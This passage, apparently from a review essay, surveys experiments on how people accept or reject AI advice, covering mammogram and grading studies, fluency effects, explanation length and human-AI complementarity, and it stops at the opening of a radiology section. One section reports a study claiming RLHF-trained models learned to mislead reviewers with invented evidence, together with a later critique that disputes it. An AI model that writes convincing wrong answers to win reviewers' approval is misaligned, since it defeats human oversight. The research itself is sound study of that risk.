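*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Expertise evidently helps people resist a wrong suggestion. Like the earlier results, though, these figures compare good advice with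 bad, and the review warns against applying them directly to practice.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People may accept wrong answers whether they come from an AI or a person. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10 (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had.

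The mark was always wrong. In one version the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and in the other the student had one right and deserved 2. A checklist beside the work showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's, a difference of 0.2 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds and subjects, the difference was 0.3 points, which is the 22% they report. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

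Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explains the pattern in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." That may be right, but the teachers' ratings count somewhat against it, because they rated the colleague as more able than the AI whether the mark was harsh or generous. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks.

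Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology deferred most to the AI's harsh mark, although Goulas and colleagues advise caution about comparing these groups. An employer choosing people to review an AI's work should not assume that the keenest AI users will be the best at catching its errors.

The difference between the two labels was fairly small. Under both labels, teachers' marks were on average well over a point from the fair one, even with the checklist in front of them. It is unclear whether the 5 on the page caused this gap, because no group marked the work without seeing a 5, and some teachers may have thought that a student with one right answer out of five deserved more than 2.

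### Danish doctors and the AI label

In Denmark, the AI label had nearly the opposite effect. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 primary care physicians to estimate the chance that patients in written cases had a urinary tract infection. The physicians then revised their estimates after seeing a positive or negative result from either a dipstick (a common urine test) or an AI tool that predicted infection from the patient's records.

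The researchers told both groups that their result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of those without one. Suppose 100 of 200 patients are infected. Of the infected patients, 80 test positive and 20 negative, and of the others, 40 test positive and 60 negative. A positive result therefore raises the chance of infection from 50% to 67% (80 in 120), and a negative one lowers it to 25% (20 in 80), whether the result comes from an AI or a paper strip.

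The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after seeing a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41%) less after seeing an AI result. The difference was partly because some physicians almost ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw its results changed their estimates by less than 3 points in most cases, compared with about 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

The physicians reacted especially weakly to negative AI results. In the example, a negative result should move the estimate by 25 points and a positive one by only 17. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI, and they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. A patient who didn't need antibiotics could be worse off because the doctor paid too little attention to the AI.

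The teachers and the doctors may have reacted differently for several reasons. The teachers compared an AI with a colleague, while the doctors compared it with a test they had used for years. The AI gave the teachers a finished mark, but the doctors one more piece of evidence. The doctors had also written down their own estimate before they saw the result. Nobody has varied these features one at a time in the same experiment, so it's hard to say which matters most. But the Danish result is good evidence against the idea that professionals generally trust a result more because it comes from an AI.

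### Is it reasonable to follow the AI?

Most of these experiments included far more wrong answers than people encounter in ordinary use. Someone whose AI is right 95% of the time, and who has no easy way to spot the other 5%, may do best to follow it every time. She will then accept every wrong answer, so an experiment with many wrong answers will make this policy look worse than it is in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system is better than the person.

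Their first study supports this objection. If the AI is right a share r of the time, and people use it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be 71.0% × r + 31.5% × (1 − r). That exceeds the 45.8% they managed alone whenever r is above about 36%. An AI that was right 95% of the time would bring them to 69%. Wharton Executive Education (2026), in a summary of the research from Shaw and Nave's university, writes that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI," but deferring to the AI also raised people's accuracy by 25 points when it was right.

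Reviewers can also make their answers worse by overruling an AI that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Someone who overrode such an AI at random would reject three right answers for every wrong one. With explanations added, people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, but their decisions became more accurate overall. People seem to be misled less often in more natural conditions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. A wrong AI answer misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a right one. However, when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, they misled teams more than 10% of the time.

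The objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that these experiments show people would be better off without AI. It also means that high rates of following the AI, such as Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, are weak evidence of bad judgement.

This argument is weaker when applied to the experiments on labels. The Greek teachers could count the right answers on the checklist, so they didn't need to know whether the AI was usually reliable. The Danish doctors knew exactly how reliable each result was and still treated the results differently depending on the label. In both cases the label changed people's judgements even though it gave them little or no reason to change them.

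The fall below unaided accuracy also holds up, although it doesn't show that anyone was irrational. A person may be right to follow an AI, but her employer would then be wrong to count on her to catch its mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions like the puzzles and gets 50 wrong. At the rates in Shaw and Nave's first study, people who could see its answers would get about 16 of those 50 right, while people who had never seen them would get about 23 right. The second group would be a better source of corrections, but they would also get about 515 of the other 950 questions wrong, so sorting out their disagreements with the AI would take a lot of work.

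It is hard to know whether accuracy would fall more or less in ordinary use. If people check less when errors are rare, as the research on attention suggests, they might catch even fewer. But the planted errors were in puzzles that nearly half of people could solve alone. A strong AI's real mistakes may come mostly on questions its reviewers couldn't have answered anyway, in which case wrong answers would lower their accuracy less.

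The rise in confidence is the most troubling finding, but it needs careful interpretation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Several better models answered most of the same film questions correctly in the researchers' tests, so someone used to those models might reasonably have expected a good answer. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens to "I don't know" answers when the AI is usually right.

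Past experience with AI can justify higher confidence overall, but a reviewer's confidence is more useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rated their confidence in each answer separately. Their average confidence was 82.2 with the AI available and 77.5 without it, and it was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. People were more often right when they were surer, but an organisation that asked reviewers to escalate only the answers they doubted would still miss many of the AI's errors.

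The case for following a reliable adviser also depends on people being able to tell which advisers are reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed some of the AIs to argue for the right answer in the early conversations and others to argue for the wrong one.

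When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong 21% of the time. When nobody told them the answers, the figures were 38% for the AI that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, and the researchers concluded that the AI's record made no difference. Participants relied on the AI heavily from the beginning and stopped only when they saw it make mistakes. A bookkeeper who never hears about the invoices she wrongly approved is like the participants who weren't told the answers. She would probably trust her AI about as much whether it was right or wrong.

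## How fluent explanations make reasoning look settled

A reviewer who never finds out which of an AI's answers were right has to judge each one partly by how it reads. Clear writing used to be a reasonable sign that the writer had thought the matter through. But an AI model can write just as clearly when it is wrong, as in the explanation that put the ball at 10 cents.

### Readable statements and true ones

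In the classic experiment on this, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background and asked whether they were true. Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out well, and others were in less visible colours such as yellow or light blue. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. Since the colour had nothing to do with whether a statement was true, ease of reading must have influenced some of their judgements.

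Making statements easier to read had a small effect on whether people believed them, about 0.13 of a standard deviation by a later estimate, and the effect may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but were no more inclined to believe them.

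The evidence is better for repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about 0.37 of a standard deviation, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Earlier research found that the effect persists when people are paid to be accurate and when they know the relevant facts. Repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory, so fluency may not be the whole cause. In a typical study, people see separate statements twice, so we can't infer whether an AI answer becomes more convincing by stating its conclusion at both the beginning and the end.

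Trusting what reads easily can be reasonable. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people do it because they have learned that fluent statements tend to be true. In one of its three experiments, people first completed a learning phase in which fluency and truth were related differently, and their usual tendency to believe fluent statements then reversed.

AI can weaken the relationship between good writing and careful work without anyone noticing. Suppose a manager receives 100 reports, half of them careful, and that 80% of the careful reports and 20% of the careless ones are well written. Then 40 careful and 10 careless reports read well, so a well-written report has an 80% chance of being careful. If everyone then uses AI to polish their reports and they all read well, the chance falls to 50%. The manager could learn to stop relying on the writing, but only if she finds out which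 polished reports were wrong.

### Following an argument and being able to produce it

Suppose a headteacher asks an AI why her school's maths results improved. The AI credits a new homework scheme. It points out that the scheme started in September, that the classes that used it most also improved the most, and that teachers say their pupils are more confident. She checks all three claims and they are true.

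The analysis doesn't mention that the exam was easier this year and results rose across the country, or that keener classes may have used the scheme more. It still looks complete, like the AI's explanation for the fall in March sales, and each sentence leads naturally to the next. By the end she may feel she could have written it herself.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 how far off that feeling can be, in experiments that Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe step by step:

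1. People learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing how the mechanism worked, and then read an expert's explanation.
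5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

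People may recognise the general outline of how something works and mistake this for knowing the details, until having to explain it exposes the gaps. But this can't fully account for the illusion of understanding, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon exposes it too. People may be learning more generally how little they can explain.

Expertise doesn't necessarily help. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from the field they had studied, but not everyday topics. So a specialist who reviews an AI's work in her own field may be especially likely to think she could have produced it.

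However, Rozenblit and Keil asked about familiar objects, not explanations that people had just read. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that AI will make the illusion worse, partly because people may feel they already know whatever they can easily look up. That is plausible, but a good explanation can also fill gaps in people's understanding. The headteacher would find out whether the AI's explanation had filled hers if a governor asked her to explain the improvement without the text.

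### Longer explanations and higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an AI's answer from its explanation. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from one model (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o) and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also recorded the probability the model calculated for its answer, but didn't show it to participants.

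When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations than with the single sentence.

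A longer explanation can justify more confidence because it contains more claims that could turn out to be false, but only if the reader can check some of them. Most of these participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

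People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people were better at telling which answers to doubt. Their own answers didn't improve, presumably because knowing an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. The warning would be more useful to a reviewer who could look things up.

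The models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only about 50% to 63% of the time. People's overconfidence would matter less with a model that was nearly always right, but a better model would not obviously make readers less impressed by length.

### Training a model on people's approval

Developers may also unintentionally train models to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, training could reward answers for seeming correct even when they are wrong.

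Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training two small models with human feedback barely improved their accuracy but made reviewers more likely to approve their mistakes. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

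Researchers cited this result widely as a warning about human review, but it now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and experiments and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but Wen and colleagues' figures are no longer good evidence of how large that effect is.

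Reviewers could catch a smaller share of a model's errors after training even if the model didn't learn to mislead anyone. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 with obvious mistakes and 40 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 80% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, or 56 altogether. If training then removes 50 of the obvious mistakes, reviewers will catch 8 of the remaining 10 and the same 8 subtle ones, or 16 out of 50. Their catch rate has fallen from 56% to 32%, although fewer errors get through (34 instead of 44). The remaining errors will look more convincing on average, simply because people found and removed most of the obvious ones.

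### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

If explanations can mislead reviewers, showing them something else might be better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* by asking people to fact-check sentences written by AI. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers compared people who worked alone with nine groups who saw different parts of this output.

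The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure and gave the right verdict only 60.5% of the time. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help clearly improved accuracy.

The reason becomes clearer when the results are split by whether the AI's verdict was right:

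| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than working alone |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict together helped people most when the AI was right, but did the most harm when it was wrong. People also over-relied on verdicts shown with only a confidence score. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a passage can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences, its verdicts did more harm overall than they would in ordinary use.

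Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked details that an AI had extracted from three science news articles. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
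|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers people rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers people accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The estimates in the last two rows follow from the two rows above them and the 30% share of wrong answers. They show why the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People with the explanation missed more than half of the errors but rejected hardly any right answers.

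If people behaved the same way with a better AI, one that was right 95% of the time, those with the explanation would be right about 95% of the time and those with the article about 90%. The explanation could then look like the best choice, but someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would also be right 95% of the time.

For answers that summarised several points, such as a study's main finding, people seemed to do best with the whole article. They did clearly better with it than with the explanation, but its advantage over the passages could have been chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything the reader needs.

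Fluency is probably not the only reason people followed the explanations. The researchers had told participants that "a different AI" would judge whether each answer was correct and explain why. They had actually asked that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Participants who thought they were reading an independent check had a fairly good reason to be reassured by it. They also couldn't open the article to check the answer themselves.

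### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The same experiment shows that an explanation may have little to do with how an answer was produced. Irons and colleagues told an AI to write wrong answers that were plausible. For a study that had used motion-activated cameras, for example, the wrong answer was drones with thermal-imaging cameras. They then gave the answer to an AI and asked for reasons. Those reasons, however persuasive, played no part in producing the answer.

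People often ask an AI to explain an answer it has already given. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models answered multiple-choice questions first and explained their answers only after a second request. A model might have given its choice a probability of only 46% and then written an explanation with no sign of doubt. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the verdict was the majority answer from up to 50 separate attempts by the same AI, so no single piece of written reasoning had produced it.

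Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this written reasoning can affect the answer but may still leave out something that mattered. Suppose an AI recommends Supplier A to a manager because of its price and delivery times. She lists the same suppliers in a different order and asks again, and the AI recommends Supplier B because of its quality. Neither explanation mentions the order of the list, even though it changed the recommendation. If she had asked only once, she would have approved the argument about price and delivery without knowing that the recommendation depended on which supplier came first.

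If the stated reasons are true and sufficient, they support the conclusion however it was reached. If Claude produced a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could rely on it without knowing how Claude found each step. People also come up with good arguments for decisions they have already made.

The manager needs to know what the AI's recommendation was actually based on if she wants to predict whether it will choose well next month. Her approval of this month's argument is little evidence that it will, because the AI may be going by something else. If a rejected supplier complains, she can defend the decision with reasons she has checked and accepts as her own, but she can't honestly say that those reasons produced the AI's recommendation.

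### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Some explanations do help people catch errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. Jain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that over-reliance often reflects a reasonable trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefits.

Suppose an AI claims that a large maze leads to exit C. A paragraph about the turns it took would be tedious to check, and many people would just accept the answer. If the AI draws its route on the maze instead, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In the rule for when a check is worth making, the drawing lowers c, the effort of checking, and probably also raises d, the chance of finding an error. A smoothly written paragraph does neither, though it may make the answer seem less likely to be wrong.

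Most of the results fit the idea that an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it gives her a check that a wrong answer would probably fail, if the check takes less work than finding the answer herself, and if she actually makes it. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study met these conditions fairly well. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments mostly had no way to check an explanation, so a longer one could reassure them without helping them judge whether the answer was right.

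It's easy to overlook that the reviewer has to actually make the check. In Jain and colleagues' study, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had the same quotations as the people who did best. They could have made the same checks, but seeing the verdict seems to have given them a reason not to.

Whether an explanation saves work also depends on the reviewer. Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with people from the same pool, who by then had more practice at checking facts, and the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

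Quick checks are less useful for catching omissions. The headteacher's AI could link every claim about the homework scheme to the school's records, and she could confirm them all in a few minutes without thinking of the easier exam. One remedy is to show the reader the case for another conclusion. Jain and colleagues tried this by giving one group complete arguments both for and against the sentence's accuracy. The group did not over-rely on the AI when its verdict was wrong, but when the verdict was right, they were no more accurate than people working alone. The researchers suspect that the group may have ignored both arguments.

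## What a human reviewer adds to an AI's accuracy

A reviewer raises an AI's accuracy only if she fixes more answers than she spoils. If she approves everything, accuracy stays the same. How many wrong answers she could fix depends on how often she is right when the AI is wrong, which researchers can measure by having people and an AI answer the same questions separately.

### Opportunity, risk and ceiling

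Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions of the kind that people overseeing AI might face, such as whether an AI's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, some of whom had help from an AI. Each question had a committee of three people who answered without help, and their most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The table compares these committees with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

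| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity, Ω, is the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong. The risk, R, is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. The ceiling is the accuracy of an imaginary referee who picks the right answer whenever either side has it:

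ceiling = Pr(AI right) + Ω = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

The referee scores 12.7 points higher than the AI (Ω) and 15.5 points higher than the committee (R). Combining the AI's and the committee's answers can therefore improve on the better of the two by at most the smaller gap, 12.7 points.

A real reviewer doesn't know which disagreements the AI got wrong. If she always sided with the committee, she would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5, ending up at the committee's 62.5%. If she tossed a coin at each disagreement, she would get about 63.9%, which is still less accurate than the AI alone. To beat the AI, she has to side with the committee in more of the cases where it is right (12.7%) than of those where the AI is right (15.5%).

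There is probably less room for improvement in ordinary use, because the researchers wanted questions on which an AI makes plenty of mistakes and left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more. Ω can't exceed the AI's error rate, so if an AI is right 95% of the time, there are at most 5 points to gain. In an earlier project, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found an Ω of only 8.9%. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3% when they chose between the AI's answers and people's according to how confident each was.

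### Errors that people and AI share

If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong on about 13% of Shi and colleagues' questions (34.7% of 37.5%). Both were wrong on 22%, which is 9 points more. This excess lowers Ω and R by 9 points each, from 21.7% and 24.5%. Some of it is unavoidable, because some questions confuse both people and the AI.

Errors overlapped more between two AI models than between people and an AI. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.41 between people and an AI. People were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. An organisation looking for a second opinion should therefore consider which cases a candidate gets wrong, as well as how many.

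When people and the AI, Sonnet, disagreed about simple household tasks, Sonnet's mistakes were mostly accepting unsafe tasks, and people's were mostly refusing safe ones. People refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only 2 that Sonnet refused. They also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and accepted only 1 that Sonnet refused. Someone who knew this could trust people's refusals when safety mattered most and put up with a few unnecessary ones.

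A general rule for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's was much harder to find. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, AI model, type of help and measure of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone. One rule was to take the more consistent side's answer, or the AI's in a tie. It missed 39 of the corrections people made on unsafe household tasks because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

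### When help makes people agree with the AI

In another part of the study, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason, and then chose their own answer. The researchers hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the AI's first choice was wrong. The figures below compare both groups' answers with the answers Sonnet gave alone. Some are calculated from the published figures.

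| | Without help | With three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right when the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Committee right when the AI was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Ω | 12.7% | about 7% |
| Ceiling | 78.0% | about 72% |
| Committee right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The first row is the catch rate. The AI was wrong on 34.7% of questions, so a catch rate of 20.6% gives an Ω of 0.206 × 34.7%, or about 7%. People lost 5.6 points of accuracy on questions the AI got wrong and gained 4.8 points on those it got right. These changes nearly cancel out, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the loss of nearly half of the possible corrections.

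A second kind of help split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. This time the errors were Gemini's, and reviewers caught 21.8% of them with the help and 36.2% without it. Overall accuracy was 2 points higher with the help, so it would have looked like a success if accuracy had been the only measure.

One example shows how a reason can sway people's judgement. A user had asked an AI about studies of music's bad effects on hormones, and raters had to say which of two nearly identical replies the user preferred. One reply ended by asking whether the studies resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user preferred that reply, and all three unaided raters chose it. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates chose the other reply, after reading that the movie question seemed out of place. None of them could see the earlier conversation,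 which may well have mentioned a movie.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences. They recruited people for each condition in separate rounds, and they can't confirm from their records that they assigned people at random. Small differences in procedure can also have large effects. On one dataset, the unassisted group mistakenly included some older answers, which gave it about seven judgements per question instead of three. Because larger committees vote more accurately, the extra answers alone reversed the apparent effect of the help until the researchers removed them.

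The finding is still plausible, because randomized experiments, such as Shaw and Nave's with the puzzles, have shown that wrong AI answers can lower people's accuracy. But they don't always do so. When Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the AI got wrong, people scored 5.3 points higher than without help, though that difference could be chance.

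### Separate judgements and a tiebreaker

One way to keep an AI from influencing people is to hide its answer from them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but the second person is needed only when the first disagrees with the AI.

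Suppose each person is right with probability p_H and the AI with probability p_AI, and that their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

| Route to the right answer | Probability | People 70%, AI 80% | People 70%, AI 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | p_H × p_AI | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| AI wrong, both people right | (1 − p_AI) × p_H² | 9.8% | 2.45% |
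| First person wrong, AI and second person right | (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H | 16.8% | 19.95% |
| Total | | 82.6% | 88.9% |

When the AI is 80% accurate, the tree is more accurate than the AI or either person alone. But the tree is only 88.9% accurate when the AI is 95% accurate, so the organisation would do better to use the AI on its own.

To find where the balance tips, it helps to notice that the tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. This corrects an error if the AI is wrong and both people are right, which has probability (1 − p_AI) × p_H². It creates one if the AI is right and both people are wrong, which has probability p_AI × (1 − p_H)². Setting the two equal and solving for p_AI gives the break-even accuracy:

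p_AI = p_H² / (p_H² + (1 − p_H)²)

For people who are right 70% of the time, this is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. An AI more accurate than that does better without them. The figure is 69.2% if people are right 60% of the time and 98.8% if they are right 90%, so skilled people can improve on an AI that is considerably more accurate than either of them alone.

Berger and colleagues applied the tree to 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the procedure rather than having people carry it out. For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. On all 10 datasets, the tree was more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, with an overall difference of 4.45 percentage points.

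The tree uses more human work, so the comparison isn't quite even. It needed a second person to break ties in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people given AI advice worked alone. Part of the tree's advantage may come from asking that second person. Organisations could limit the cost by having junior staff judge every case and a senior expert break the ties. In the five datasets where this could be tested, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better when someone from the most accurate third broke their ties than when they had AI advice.

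Surprisingly, the tree was worse than advised people at catching the AI's errors. The difference comes from how each handled disagreements:

| | Ended with the AI's answer when it was right | Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who disagreed with the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreakers in the tree | 71% | 47% |

The advised people mostly kept their own answers whether or not the AI was right. Tiebreakers had no answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI about twice as often. But when the AI was wrong, they were often wrong too. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have been equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong.

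The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than the advised people when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, the tree gained about 8 correct decisions per 100 cases and lost about 3. An organisation that cares equally about every error should therefore prefer the tree. At these rates, advised people would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer from the AI did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

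### Why people follow AI too much in one study and too little in another

The people who ignored the AI's correct advice relied on it too little, while many of Shaw and Nave's participants relied on the chatbot too much. These results are easier to reconcile if, as Berger and colleagues propose, we treat the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the general readiness to accept advice as separate things. They borrow this idea from signal detection theory, which analyses how people pick out real signals from noise.

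In the 10 datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. When Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The second group was much more willing to accept advice, but the gap between right and wrong answers was 13 or 14 points in both. The comparison is rough, because Shaw and Nave's figures include answers people would have given anyway. Still, it suggests that people in both situations were poor at telling good advice from bad, and differed mainly in what they did when unsure.

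That difference probably depends partly on whether people already had an answer. In the datasets on deepfakes and rearrest, people gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's, so accepting its advice when it disagreed meant admitting a mistake. Someone who opens a chatbot before solving a puzzle has no earlier answer to give up. The Danish doctors, who changed their estimates less for an AI than for a dipstick, had also written down an estimate first. Asking reviewers to record their own answer first may therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance. The cases also differed in other ways, including how hard the questions were and how much people trusted the AI.

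The best way to improve people's use of AI advice depends on how accurate the people and the AI each are. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, which is close to chance. These people would have done better by accepting more advice, even without getting better at judging it. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting more advice wouldn't have helped. They needed to get much better at recognising when the AI was right. The AI's explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to judge its advice or their readiness to accept it.

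### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the chance that chest X-rays showed particular problems. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these problems have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists.

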